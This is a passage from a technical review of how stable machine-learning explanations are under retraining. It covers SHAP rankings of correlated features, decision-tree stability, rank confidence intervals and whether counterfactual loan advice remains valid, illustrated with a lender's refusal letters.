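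Ye and Farnia (2024), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, prove that Gaussian smoothing involves a general trade-off. As the noise level σ rises, their bound on the instability caused by changing one training record falls, but their bound on the distance between the smoothed and plain gradients rises in proportion to σ. They recommend less smoothing for debugging a particular error and more for discovering general patterns. By that standard, the explanation in a refusal letter needs little smoothing, because it concerns one decision about one applicant.

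They also split a million ImageNet photographs in half, trained an image classifier on each half, and compared the two classifiers' 500 most important pixels for each test image. Smoothing raised the average overlap from 6 to 12 per cent, still far below the scores of 90 per cent or more on tabular data.

The tabular scores may therefore partly reflect how little the explanations varied between people. With enough smoothing, SmoothGrad averages over such a wide area that everyone receives nearly the same list. A lender can test for this by comparing explanations of different applicants under one model. If 90 per cent of random pairs of applicants share the same top five features with the same signs, then 90 per cent agreement after retraining is no better than the agreement between random applicants. Meyer and colleagues' scores can't settle the question, because they measure stability, not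 faithfulness.

### Models trained with and without a record

An earlier measure, proposed by Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020) in *How Good is your Explanation?*, does not reward all stability. They argue that an explanation should stay much the same when the record it explains is removed from the training data, but should change if the prediction changes.

One test divides the data into five parts and trains five networks, each without one part. For each record, it compares the explanation from the network trained without it with those from the other four, since two networks that both trained on a record might agree only because both had memorised it. The distance between two explanations is one minus the absolute value of the Spearman correlation between their feature rankings, so a complete reversal of the ranking oddly counts as no change.

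They sort the comparisons into two groups and ignore cases in which both networks are wrong. When both are right, the explanations should be close. The first score, mean generalisability, is

**MeGe = 1 ÷ (1 + mean distance when both networks are right)**

The explanations should be further apart when only one network is right than when both are. The second score, relative consistency (ReCo), measures how well a single distance threshold separates the two groups, from 0 for no separation to 1 for perfect separation. An explainer that always gives the same explanation would score a perfect 1 on MeGe but 0 on ReCo, because its explanations would be equally close in both groups.

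To check MeGe and ReCo, Fel and colleagues damaged their networks by adding noise to the weights or training on wrong labels. Both scores fell, while a standard faithfulness score hardly changed, which makes sense because an explanation can faithfully describe a bad model.

On ImageNet, SmoothGrad had a MeGe of 0.36 and a ReCo of 0.02, compared with 0.40 and 0.20 for plain gradients. The best results were 0.66 and 0.59, for RISE, a method that hides random parts of an image and measures how the prediction changes. SmoothGrad's low scores seem to contradict Meyer and colleagues' findings, but the tests were very different. Meyer and colleagues slightly altered records with at most 23 features. In Fel and colleagues' test, a quarter of each network's training images were absent from the other's training set, and the explanations ranked some 50,000 pixels.

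The model mattered as much as the explainer. Fel and colleagues also tested 1-Lipschitz networks, whose output can never change by more than the input does. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, these networks raised SmoothGrad's ReCo from 0.15 to 0.90 and that of plain gradients from 0.15 to 0.81, with similar accuracy, though one of the seven explainers, Grad-CAM++, got worse. The improvements fit the first step of Meyer and colleagues' bound, in which a less sensitive model allows a smaller change in the weights.

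Thomas Fel later found that stability was not enough to make such explanations useful. In his thesis, *Sparks of Explainability* (2024), attribution maps helped real users spot biases in simple cases but were of little use for understanding models in complex ones.

### Confidence intervals for ranks

For a global report, the lender can retrain the model many times and ask which differences in rank it can trust. Neuhof and Benjamini (2024), in *Confident Feature Ranking*, compare every pair of features with a paired t-test across the retrained models. They then adjust the results for the number of tests, so that the chance of even one false ordering stays below a chosen level. With n features, and with 1 as the top rank, each feature's interval is

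**from 1 + (features significantly more important) to n − (features significantly less important)**

In the loan model, the debt ratio might be significantly more important than every other feature, and account age significantly less important. If the differences among income, card utilisation and credit history aren't significant, the debt ratio has rank 1, account age has rank 5, and the other three each have a rank interval from 2 to 4.

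Neuhof and Benjamini applied the method to random forests trained on samples of 3,000 records from COMPAS, a dataset on criminal reoffending. The forests had nearly the same accuracy, but the feature ranking from ten forests was still uncertain, and they repeated the analysis with 40. In simulations, intervals from a simple bootstrap of the ranks sometimes did not contain the true ranks. The new method's intervals almost always did, but they were wider than necessary.

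These intervals describe a feature's rank by average importance over many retrained models, not its rank in the next model. Suppose income's importance exceeds credit history's by 0.01 on average, and this gap has a standard deviation of 0.04 across models. With 400 retrained models, the test would almost certainly detect the difference, but credit history would rank above income in about 40 per cent of them. A lender that wants to know how its next update could change the ranking should report that percentage too.

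### The whole ranking or only the top

Some types of model rank all features in a stable order, while others are stable only for the most important features. In *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, Balfaqih and Arief (2026) trained models to predict whether medical supplies would travel by air or by land or sea. The data covered 5,964 shipments and 47 features, 38 of them yes-or-no columns for the destination country. They trained each model on 20 random splits of the data and compared global SHAP importance for all 190 pairs of runs.

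Logistic regression had the most stable full ranking, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.917. Two tree ensembles, a random forest and a gradient boosting model, averaged 0.76 to 0.79. However, the ensembles had the most stable top five features, with Jaccard overlaps of 0.76 for the forest and 0.80 for boosting. A small neural network had an overlap of 0.38, compared with about 0.06 for random selections.

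The ensembles' correlations were lower because many features at the bottom of the ranking had almost no importance and changed places at random. Neuhof and Benjamini had found the same problem in a dataset with 118 features. Their model gave 31 of them an importance of zero, so the interval for each covered all 31 lowest ranks. The ensembles were also the most accurate models, at about 87 per cent, compared with 83 to 85 per cent for the others.

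Each run explained 100 records from a new test set and built a new background of 25 typical records, so the scores reflect these changes as well as the effect of retraining. The comparison between model types is still fair because all of them used the same splits.

Changing the model type altered the explanations more than retraining an ensemble did. After averaging over the 20 runs, the top-five lists of different models had a mean overlap of only 0.44. Faulty explanations probably didn't cause this disagreement, because SHAP had found features that the models used. Replacing the top five SHAP features with average values changed predicted probabilities by 18.3 percentage points, against 4.7 for random features. Balfaqih and Arief advise acting on the features that rank highly in every model and treating the others as hypotheses.

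Meyer and colleagues found a similar advantage for ensembles in preliminary tests on HELOC, where random forests had much more stable explanations than single decision trees. Limiting the depth of the trees helped in only some cases.

### When the model is its own explanation

A small decision tree can be understood without SHAP values, but a tiny change in the training data can change its first question. Suppose a program builds a tree from 200 past borrowers and starts with the question that sorts the most of them correctly into defaulters and repayers. "Is the debt ratio above 3?" sorts 140 correctly, and "Is card utilisation above 0.7?" sorts 139. The lender then discovers that one borrower recorded as a defaulter had repaid. She had a high debt ratio and low card utilisation, so the debt question now sorts 139 correctly and the card question sorts 140.

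The new tree starts with card utilisation. Each branch now contains different borrowers, so the questions further down may change as well. The two trees may be almost equally accurate, but an applicant who asks how the lender decides would get a different explanation depending on which tree the lender used. A list of if-then rules has the same weakness when the program chooses each rule using only the cases that earlier rules didn't cover.

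Counting how often the first question changes over 200 retrained trees is a simple test, but it can be too harsh. Two trees may ask the same questions in a different order and treat everyone identically. Bertsimas and Digalakis (2023), in *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models*, review several ways of comparing trees:

| Comparison | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions | Share of records that both trees classify alike | Misses different reasons for the same decision |
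| Size and shape | Differences in depth or number of questions | Trees of the same shape can ask different questions |
| Decision regions | Chance that a random record falls in equivalent regions of both trees | Doesn't compare the trees' structures directly |
| Edit distance | Steps needed to turn one tree into the other | Treats logically equivalent trees as different |
| Matched paths | Differences between the paths of the two trees after the best pairing | Depends on the weight given to a change of class |

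The last is their own method. It treats a tree as a set of paths, each with a range of values for every feature and a final decision, and finds the pairing of paths with the smallest total distance. For numerical features, the distance between two paths is

**Σ (change in upper limit + change in lower limit) ÷ (2 × full range of the feature) + λ if the decisions differ**

Suppose debt ratios run from 0 to 10 and card utilisation from 0 to 1. Changing "refuse if debt ratio is above 3" to "above 3.2" gives a distance of 0.2 ÷ 20, or 0.01. Replacing the original rule with "refuse if card utilisation is above 0.7" gives 3 ÷ 20 + 0.7 ÷ 2, or 0.50. Unlike a count of changed questions, the measure therefore distinguishes a moved threshold from a new reason.

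Bertsimas and Digalakis use this distance to select the most stable trees from a set of candidates. In six medical applications, stability improved by 38 per cent on average, and predictive power fell by 4.6 per cent. Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends on the use, and a hospital might reasonably refuse to give up any accuracy in predicting deaths.

Researchers have since tried changing how the tree is built. The usual method for numerical outcomes picks the split that leaves the least total variation in the two resulting groups. *Stabilizing the Splits through Minimax Decision Trees* (2025) instead minimises the variation in whichever group varies more. *Is Model Instability just Noise to be Tolerated* (2026) reports that deeper trees are less stable, and that Gini impurity, a common criterion for choosing splits, gives more stable performance than the alternative, entropy, with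 no drawback. The paper's best combination of settings made performance much more stable but barely changed how similar the trees' structures were.

A model's explanation can also change while its predictions stay stable. *Beyond Point Prediction* (2026) condenses a random forest into a single representative tree. These representative trees used the same features across different subsets of the data. Ordinary decision trees varied considerably in the features they used, yet their predictions were very slightly more stable. A lender that publishes its tree as the explanation therefore has to test the stability of the tree's splits and its decisions separately.

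## Why correlated features swap places in importance rankings

Suppose most of the lender's applicants owe similar amounts. Someone with a low income will then usually have a high debt ratio, so the two features carry almost the same information about risk. One retrained model might rely mainly on income and another mainly on the debt ratio, while their predictions stay nearly identical.

Boosted tree models are especially prone to this because they build trees one after another, fitting each to the errors of those before it. If a first split on the debt ratio would remove 10.1 per cent of the error and a split on income 10.0 per cent, the program chooses the debt ratio, and that tree also removes most of the error that income could have explained. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) argue in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* that being chosen first gives a feature a small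 advantage in every later tree, and that these advantages add up until the feature has most of the credit. If the lender corrected one default record, the program might choose income first instead, and the ranking would reverse with almost no change in accuracy.

Adding trees to one model makes its importance rankings less stable across retraining. Caraker and colleagues simulated data with ten groups of five features and a correlation of 0.9 within each group. They retrained each type of model 50 times and compared the global SHAP rankings. The average Spearman correlation between rankings was 0.958 when they kept the best of 30 tuned models and 0.938 for a single model with about 15,000 trees. Averaging the attributions of independently trained models raised it to 0.977. These gaps are small partly because most pairs of features came from different groups. On a breast cancer dataset in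 which 21 pairs of features had correlations above 0.9, the rank correlation was 0.376 for the best single model and 0.925 for the averaged attributions.

### The impossibility theorem

In a theorem of May 2026, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, show that no method of ranking can fully remove this problem. They define three properties:

- **Faithful:** the ranking puts one feature above another whenever the model gives it a larger attribution.
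- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every model that the lender might have trained.
- **Complete:** the ranking puts every pair of features in order, with no ties.

The proof needs only two equally good models, one that gives the debt ratio more importance and one that gives income more. A complete ranking must put one of the two features first, say the debt ratio, and a stable ranking must put that feature first for both models. But a ranking that is faithful to the second model must put income first, so no ranking can be complete, stable and faithful at once.

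Caraker and colleagues call the proof "deliberately simple", and its premise does most of the work. A single ranking obviously can't match two models that disagree. The harder questions are when such models exist and how often training produces them, and the answers need further assumptions:

| Result | Assumption |
|---|---|
| No ranking has all three properties | Equally good models rank the pair in opposite orders |
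| Each order occurs half the time | Both features have the same relation to the outcome, and training treats them alike |
| In boosted trees, the first feature gets 1/(1 − ρ²) times the attribution of the other, where ρ is their correlation | Attributions are proportional to the number of splits, and each split captures all of a feature's signal |
| Averaging produces an exact tie | Each feature comes first in equally many models |
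| No other unbiased method is more precise than the mean | Attributions vary normally between models |

They checked most of the theory in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. This shows that the results follow from the assumptions, but not that real models satisfy those assumptions.

Two correlated features will not swap places often if one is clearly more important. Let Δ be the average gap between their attributions and σ the standard deviation of that gap across models. The share of models that reverse the usual order is then about

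**reversal rate = Φ(−Δ/σ)**

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A gap as large as the noise gives a reversal rate of 16 per cent. Caraker and colleagues tested the formula on 1,325 pairs from six datasets. It was accurate when the gap was at least half the noise, but for smaller gaps it predicted an average of 40 per cent and the observed rate was 18 per cent.

In data from the loan company Lending Club, borrowers' age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age contributed about three times as much to the predictions, and their order in the ranking never reversed. In the breast cancer data, tumour perimeter and area had a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance, and their order reversed in 48 per cent of comparisons.

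The version of SHAP that draws only plausible values for absent features doesn't avoid the problem either. Caraker and colleagues prove that the theorem still applies if the two features have equal causal effects. It is unclear how large a difference in effects would restore a stable order, because two of their experiments conflict. At a correlation of 0.9 and a difference of 0.2, the reversal rate was 48 per cent in one and zero in the other.

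### Boosted trees, lasso and random forests

The type of model affects how unevenly it divides credit between two similar features:

| Model | How it treats the pair | Larger attribution ÷ smaller, in theory |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | The first choice affects all later trees | 1/(1 − ρ²), or 5.3 at ρ = 0.9 |
| Lasso | It keeps one feature and gives the other a weight of zero | Infinite |
| Random forest | Each tree chooses independently | Approaches 1 as the number of trees grows |

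The boosted-tree formula greatly overstates the imbalance in practice. In simulations at a correlation of 0.9, Caraker and colleagues measured ratios from 1.3 at tree depth three to 2.5 at depth ten. They did not test the lasso and forest results on data. A real lasso may keep both features if each adds some information.

Correlated features can swap ranks even when a random forest divides credit equally between them. If income and the debt ratio have attributions of 0.251 and 0.250, a tiny change in those values can reverse their order.

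A fixed seed can hide the instability. Caraker and colleagues found that XGBoost, a program for boosted trees, produces identical models for every seed if it uses all the records and features for each tree. But when they kept the seed fixed and trained on different 80 per cent samples of the breast cancer data, 45 of the 435 feature pairs became unstable. A lender could therefore get the same ranking every time it retrained on the same data, then see the order change at the next data refresh.

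### How common the problem is

To estimate how often this happens, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 XGBoost models on each of 77 public datasets, changing only the seed. They counted a dataset as unstable if at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 had a reversal rate above 10 per cent. By this measure, 52 datasets (68 per cent) were unstable. The share was 35 per cent for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93 per cent for the rest.

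The result shows that the problem is widespread, but not that 68 per cent of explanations are wrong. A dataset counts as unstable if it has just one unstable pair, even if both features are unimportant, and datasets with more features have more pairs that could qualify. Caraker and colleagues call 68 per cent a lower bound because a test with 20 models often misses borderline pairs. But a pair can also exceed the threshold by chance. By their calculation, a pair with a true reversal rate of only 5 per cent has a 7.5 per cent chance of doing so. A dataset with 20 such pairs would have about a 79 per cent chance of counting as unstable if the pairs varied independently.

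A simulation of loan refusals used 10,000 applications with five correlated types of income, such as salary and bonuses, and three unrelated features. For 43 per cent of the 6,602 applicants refused, the main reason depended on which of 25 models the lender used. The most common swap was between salary and bonus, which would probably matter less to an applicant than a swap between income and debt.

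Repeated retraining can move a ranking a long way from where it started. In another simulation, with features correlated at 0.9, Caraker and colleagues retrained a model over 50 successive rounds, adding 5 per cent noise to the data each time:

| Round | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 0.34 |
| 31 | 0.18 |
| 50 | 0.42 |

They attribute the recovery at round 50 to the noise reaching saturation, but saturation would explain a levelling off better than a rise. The ranking may have moved back towards its starting point by chance. The accumulated noise also weakened the real signal in the data, so correlation may not account for the whole decline. Repeating the simulation with uncorrelated features would separate the two effects.

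### Averaging models and reporting ties

The usual remedy gives up completeness. The lender averages attributions over several models and reports a tie when it can't separate two features:

1. Train at least five models as in the retraining test, changing the seed or the data, and calculate every feature's global importance in each.
2. For each pair of features, calculate the difference in importance in each model, then **Z = |mean difference| ÷ (standard deviation ÷ √M)**, where M is the number of models.
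3. Report a tie if Z is below the cut-off, or train more models if the result is close.
4. Rank the remaining features by their average importance.

Suppose five models give these results:

| Feature | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Income | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Card utilisation | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

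The debt ratio leads income by 0.01 on average, but the difference has a standard deviation of 0.094, so Z is only 0.24. Income leads card utilisation by 0.126 with a standard deviation of 0.036, which gives a Z of 7.9. The lender should report the debt ratio and income as tied for first place and card utilisation as third.

Caraker and colleagues use a cut-off of 1.96, which is too low for five models. A t-test, which allows for the uncertainty in the standard deviation, requires 2.78. Testing many pairs also needs a correction, such as the one in Neuhof and Benjamini's rank intervals. When some features are tied, a report can use these intervals to list every feature whose interval reaches the top k. At a 95 per cent confidence level, the list includes all the true top k features at least 95 per cent of the time, though it may contain more than k features.

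Like those rank intervals, the test concerns average importance, not the order in the next model. Caraker and colleagues state that the reversal rate is at most about 2.5 per cent when Z exceeds 1.96, but this contradicts their own formula for the rate, Φ(−Z/√M), where M is the number of models. With 25 models and a Z of 1.96, about 35 per cent of individual models would reverse the order.

### How many models to train

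Averaging M models divides the standard deviation of the gap by √M. To keep the chance of putting a pair in the wrong order at or below 5 per cent, the average gap must be at least 1.645 of these smaller standard deviations, so

**M ≥ 1.645² × σ²/Δ² ≈ 2.71 × σ²/Δ²**

If the gap is 0.02 and the noise is 0.06, three times as large, the lender needs 2.71 × 9 = 24.4 models, rounded up to 25. A single model would get the order wrong 37 per cent of the time, and an average of 25 would get it wrong 4.8 per cent of the time. Two separately trained sets of 25 would disagree on the order about 9 per cent of the time, because either could be wrong. Cutting the error rate to 1 per cent takes 49 models.

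Pairs with a smaller gap in importance need many more models. For the perimeter and area measurements in the breast cancer data, the gap was about 0.15 times the noise, so the formula gives about 120 models. With averages of 25 models, the order still reversed 30 per cent of the time. Caraker and colleagues report no reversals with averages of 50, but they had only 50 models in total, so they were probably comparing the same average with itself.

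The lender has to estimate the gap and the noise from a pilot run, and five models give only a rough estimate. In the example above, the lender would need about 240 models, according to the formula, to separate the debt ratio from income. If the true gap is zero, no number of models is enough. Reporting a tie is more sensible in both cases.

Changing the seed is often enough to produce useful variety. Caraker and colleagues' full method, DASH, trains 200 boosted models with random settings and lets each tree use only 10 to 50 per cent of the features. It discards the less accurate models, then selects up to 30 that use the features differently. In the linear simulations at a correlation of 0.9, DASH was no more stable than averaging 30 models that differed only in their seeds. It was more stable on the nonlinear data (0.887 against 0.857) and the breast cancer data (0.925 against 0.862).

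Averaging across models protects much less against changes in the training data. Caraker and colleagues tested every combination of seven simulated datasets and seven model seeds, and measured how much each factor contributed to the variation in importance. DASH cut the variation due to the seed by 86 per cent, but that due to the data by only 31 per cent. The models it averages all learn from the same sample, as did the averaged networks in Prastalo and Jablonka's tests. A lender that wants to know how its ranking will hold up after a data refresh therefore has to repeat the whole averaging procedure on altered data.

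### Importance across the Rashomon set

An average hides how much the models disagree. Researchers can instead report the range of each feature's importance across the Rashomon set, which contains every model that fits the data about equally well. But *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) shows that both the set and the range change when the data are resampled. The paper's method therefore builds a separate Rashomon set for each bootstrap copy of the data and combines the results into one distribution per feature. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) recommends this approach for fields such as genetics and criminal justice, where people use importance to draw conclusions about the world and not just about one model.

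Finding every good model is practical only for simple types, such as small decision trees, but a modest sample may be enough. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) compares feature rankings from the single best tree and the best 100 trees with those from a full set of at least 10,000. It measures a feature's importance by how much worse the trees become without that feature. The single tree's ranking had a Kendall correlation of at least 0.7 with the full set's ranking on only five datasets, while the ranking from the best 100 trees reached that level on 17. On one dataset, using 100 trees instead of one raised the correlation from 0.02 to 0.59.

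When importance is measured by removing one feature at a time, removing income reduces accuracy only slightly if the model can use the debt ratio instead, and vice versa. Both features can therefore appear unimportant even when the information they share is essential, which removing them together would reveal.

The ranking also depends on how the results from different models are summarised. Suppose 95 of 100 good models rank the debt ratio above income. An average would probably put the debt ratio first, and a distribution would show the 5 per cent of exceptions. The partial order described in *Partial Order in Chaos* would leave the pair unranked, because it requires every good model to agree. The partial order suits claims that must hold whichever good model the lender chooses, while a distribution is more useful for judging how likely the next model is to rank the pair differently.

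### Explaining the deployed model

An averaged explanation may not describe the model that made the decision. Suppose an applicant's debt ratio has an attribution of 0.45 and her income 0.05 in the deployed model, but both average 0.25 across 25 models. A letter that gives the two reasons equal weight would be stable but would misrepresent how the lender scored her.

Caraker and colleagues nevertheless suggest telling refused applicants that income and debt ratio are "jointly the primary risk factors", and they call this disclosure compliant. That is hard to reconcile with the rule that a lender's reasons must relate to the factors it actually scored. In their paper on first-mover bias, they more cautiously describe the extra models as a tool for auditing that leaves the deployed model unchanged. If the extra models are used that way, the letter to the applicant should use the deployed model's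 own attributions, and the lender's internal documentation should record that the relative ranking of income and debt ratio is unstable.

The lender could avoid the conflict by deploying the ensemble. SHAP values are additive across models, so the attributions for an average of 25 scores equal the average of the 25 models' attributions. If one model gives the debt ratio 0.45 and income 0.05, and another gives them 0.05 and 0.45, a score that averages the two models depends equally on both features, and the tie correctly describes the model that made the decision.

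This works only if the lender uses the same background dataset for every model and averages the quantity it explains. If it averages probabilities but explains log-odds, or combines the models by voting, the equality fails. The lender must also average signed attributions. If income's attribution is +0.3 in one model and −0.3 in another, its contribution to the averaged score is zero, but the average of the absolute values is 0.3.

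Deploying an ensemble means running and validating 25 models instead of one. The ensemble's explanations will still change when the lender retrains it on new data, though probably less than a single model's would.

### Grouping correlated features

A single attribution for a group of correlated features can be more stable than a ranking of its members. In the five-model example, the debt ratio's importance ranged from 0.20 to 0.31, but the total for debt ratio and income stayed between 0.50 and 0.52. To calculate the group's global importance, the lender should add the signed attributions within each record before taking absolute values, because otherwise contributions that cancel in the score would inflate the total.

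Caraker and colleagues recommend publishing the group's total importance, the estimated reversal rate within the group and a statement that the individual rankings are unstable. This format works well for a global report but is less useful to an applicant, who needs to know whether to earn more or borrow less. Grouping can also hide discrimination if it combines a legitimate feature, such as income, with a proxy for a protected characteristic, such as postcode. An auditor would still need to check how the deployed model uses postcode.

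Group boundaries can also be arbitrary. Income may correlate with the debt ratio, and the debt ratio with card utilisation, while income and card utilisation are only weakly related. Whether all three belong together depends on the correlation threshold. In the Lending Club example, some correlated features have a perfectly stable order, so it makes sense to group only those that fail the pairwise test.

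The lender can also remove one of the features and retrain the model. This gives it one consistent reason to report, but changes the predictions and may discard useful information. The choice of which feature to keep may be as arbitrary as the model's first split, but the lender would make it once, deliberately, and could document why.

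## Testing whether counterfactual advice survives retraining

A counterfactual explanation tells a refused applicant what would have reversed the decision, often as advice such as "raise your income by £4,000 and you will be approved". She may need months to do that, and by then the lender may have retrained its model. Testing whether her top features stay the same, as Meyer and colleagues did, can't show whether the advice will still work. After retraining, her features could keep the same order of importance while the income needed for approval rises, or their order could change and the advice could still work.

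The main measure is validity after retraining, the share of counterfactuals that still obtain the favourable decision from the updated model. Some papers report the invalidation rate instead, which is the share that fail. Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, use this test:

1. Train a model on the old data.
2. Generate advice for everyone it refuses.
3. Train a new model of the same type, with the same settings, on later or altered data.
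4. Score the advised records with the new model and count how many it accepts.

A lender that archives its models can skip the simulation and instead generate advice with last year's model and score it with today's. It can repeat the test for gaps of three and six months, because some advice takes longer to follow than other advice.

The test assumes that the applicant's new record exactly matches the advised one. *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) shows that advice can also stop working when the model stays the same, if the data follow a trend. If the applicant's other earnings fall by £1,000 while she works towards her £4,000 raise, she ends up £1,000 short of the advised income.

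### How a safety margin works

Suppose a lender's model uses only income and approves anyone who earns at least £44,000. The lender advises an applicant on £40,000 to earn £4,000 more. Retraining then moves the cut-off to £45,000, so when she reapplies on £44,000, the lender refuses her again. Advice to reach £46,000 would have survived, but she would have needed a raise of £6,000.

The table shows the chance that the advice survives if the new cut-off varies normally, with a standard deviation of £1,000.

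| Advised income | Raise needed | Validity if the average cut-off stays at £44,000 | Validity if it rises to £45,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| £44,000 | £4,000 | 50% | 16% |
| £45,000 | £5,000 | 84% | 50% |
| £46,000 | £6,000 | 98% | 84% |
| £47,000 | £7,000 | 99.9% | 98% |

The first £1,000 of margin adds 34 percentage points of validity, and the third £1,000 adds only 2. The margin also gives some applicants a higher target than they need, since half of those who work towards £46,000 would have got the loan at £44,000.

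The standard method, proposed by Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), looks for the smallest change that reverses the decision. Its advice therefore tends to clear the cut-off by almost no margin.

### Advice under real changes in the data

Rawal and colleagues prove that cheaper advice is more likely to fail, under simplifying assumptions about how the model changes. For a linear model whose boundary moves by δ against the applicants, they derive

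**invalidation rate = 1 − e^(−ρδ)**

where 1/ρ is the average distance of the advice beyond the old boundary. If the advice lands £500 past the cut-off on average and the cut-off rises by £1,000, 86 per cent of it fails.

They then tested advice on three pairs of real datasets. The table gives invalidation rates for the Wachter method.

| Model | Bail decisions, 1978 to 1980 | Student grades, Jordan to Kuwait | German Credit, original to corrected |
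|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 98% | 66% | 4% |
| Random forest | 0.7% | 76% | 37% |
| Boosted trees | 0.5% | 57% | 24% |
| Linear support vector machine | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Larger neural network | 0.1% | 30% | 0% |

On the bail data, the logistic regression's accuracy rose from 94 to 95.4 per cent while almost all its advice failed, so monitoring accuracy would not have revealed the problem. Many results are near 0 or 100 per cent, probably because the advice lies so close to the decision boundary that one small shift in the boundary affects all of it or none. The student data are more of a stress test, because there are only about 120 records from each country and few organisations would retrain a model on another country's data.

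Advice based on a causal model of the data was no more likely to survive retraining. On the German Credit dataset, 96 per cent of it failed for the random forest.

### Advice under tiny changes in training

Advice can fail even when the data hardly change. In *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models*, Black, Fredrikson and colleagues (2021) trained 100 extra neural networks for each test, either removing one training record or changing the random seed. On the HELOC loan data, removing a record invalidated 55 per cent of the closest counterfactuals on average, and changing the seed invalidated 61 per cent. The highest invalidation rate on any dataset was 94 per cent.

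A larger change in the applicant's record did not reliably make the advice more likely to survive retraining. A neural network has many decision boundaries, so moving the record away from one can bring it closer to another. A linear model has only one, so moving further past it is always safer. In Black and colleagues' tests, the size of the change explained at most 17 per cent of the variation in invalidation, and no more than 6 per cent on five of the six datasets.

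Their remedy, Stable Neighbor Search, starts from an ordinary counterfactual and looks nearby for a record where the network is confident and its output changes slowly. It cut invalidation on HELOC to zero, but the average distance rose from 0.11 to 1.71. On German Credit, distance rose by only 39 per cent, and invalidation fell from 36 to 0 per cent after a record was removed and from 56 to 6 per cent with a new seed.

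Tree ensembles have the same weakness. Dutta, Long and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Tree-Based Ensembles*, found that dropping a single record from German Credit invalidated about 27 per cent of the closest counterfactuals for an XGBoost model. In a harder test, they trained models on one half of the HELOC training data and retrained on the other half. They also tried a simple margin, requiring the old model to give the advised record a score well above the usual 0.5:

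| Advice | Validity | Distance | Realism (−1 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score above 0.5 | 29.5% | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| Score above 0.7 | 92.2% | 0.59 | −0.01 |
| Score above 0.75 | 98.9% | 1.13 | −0.32 |
| Score above 0.8 | 100% | 2.11 | −0.70 |
| RobX | 100% | 1.52 | 0.91 |

RobX is Dutta and colleagues' own method. It scores 1,000 random records around the advised one and calculates

**stability = mean score − standard deviation of the scores**

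If the result is below a threshold τ, RobX moves the advice towards a real accepted applicant who passes the test. This keeps the advice realistic, whereas the simple margin produced records unlike those of real people. Dutta and colleagues describe the added distance as slight, but here the increase is sevenfold. A lender that could accept 92 per cent validity could use the 0.7 threshold and ask much less of its applicants, provided it checked that they could reach the advised records.

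### Worst-case and probabilistic guarantees

These validity figures are empirical rates, which describe only the retrained models in the test. A worst-case guarantee covers every model within a stated distance of the old one. *Learning-Augmented Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) gives the usual definition, in which no parameter may change by more than α. For a linear model with an intercept, the lowest possible score is then

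**worst-case score = old score − α × (1 + Σ|xⱼ|)**

where xⱼ is the value of feature j. Suppose incomes in the one-feature example have a mean of £40,000 and a standard deviation of £10,000. Let z be the number of standard deviations above the mean, and let the model approve anyone for whom 0.5z − 0.2 is at least zero. The cut-off is z = 0.4, or £44,000. If both parameters can change by 0.1, the worst case is 0.4z − 0.3, and only an income of £47,500 is safe. The guarantee nearly doubles the required raise, from £4,000 to £7,500.

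With many features, the applicant may have to make even larger changes, because in the worst case every model weight moves against them at once. *Optimal Robust Recourse with L^p-Bounded Model Change* (2025) studies bounds on the overall size of the model change, which exclude some of these extreme cases.

Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, introduced the first method of this kind, ROAR. It repeatedly finds the change in the model that would do most damage to the current advice, then adjusts the advice to withstand it. They set the bound at 0.1 and tested logistic regression on three real changes:

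| Data | Validity: Wachter | Validity: ROAR | Cost: Wachter | Cost: ROAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit, corrected | 54% | 94% | 1.02 | 3.13 |
| Small-business loans, later years | 31% | 98% | 3.57 | 3.14 |
| Student grades, another school | 29% | 67% | 8.37 | 10.88 |

ROAR optimises for the worst case but does not certify the result. A single bound did not suit all three datasets. For a neural network, ROAR relies on a LIME approximation, which can be inaccurate for the current model as well as future ones. On German Credit, the original network accepted only 78 per cent of the records ROAR recommended.

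A probabilistic guarantee allows a small risk that the advice will fail after retraining. BetaRCE, the method in *Counterfactual Explanations with Probabilistic Guarantees on their Robustness to Model Change* (2024), lets the user define the possible changes, samples retrained models and adjusts the advice until enough of them give the desired outcome. If all 32 sampled models give a record that outcome, a standard Bayesian calculation with a uniform prior gives 95 per cent confidence that at least 91 per cent of such models would. If one of the 32 does not, the 91 per cent falls to 86. The guarantee covers only models like those in the sample, so testing on bootstrap models gives little evidence of whether the advice would survive a recession.

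Dutta and colleagues prove a different bound for real accepted records that pass their stability test:

**probability of failure ≤ V² ÷ (V² + (τ − 0.5)²)**

Here V is the largest standard deviation of a record's score across retrained models. The lender has to estimate it by retraining. With V = 0.1 and τ = 0.8, the risk is at most 10 per cent. The proof assumes that a record's average score after retraining exceeds its stability.

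### The state of the field in 2026

The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) covers methods for handling uncertainty from random variation in retraining, future data and bounded parameter changes. *ElliCE* (2026) provides guarantees over an approximation of the Rashomon set, and *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) lets the user set one parameter, the minimum average probability of approval across an ensemble.

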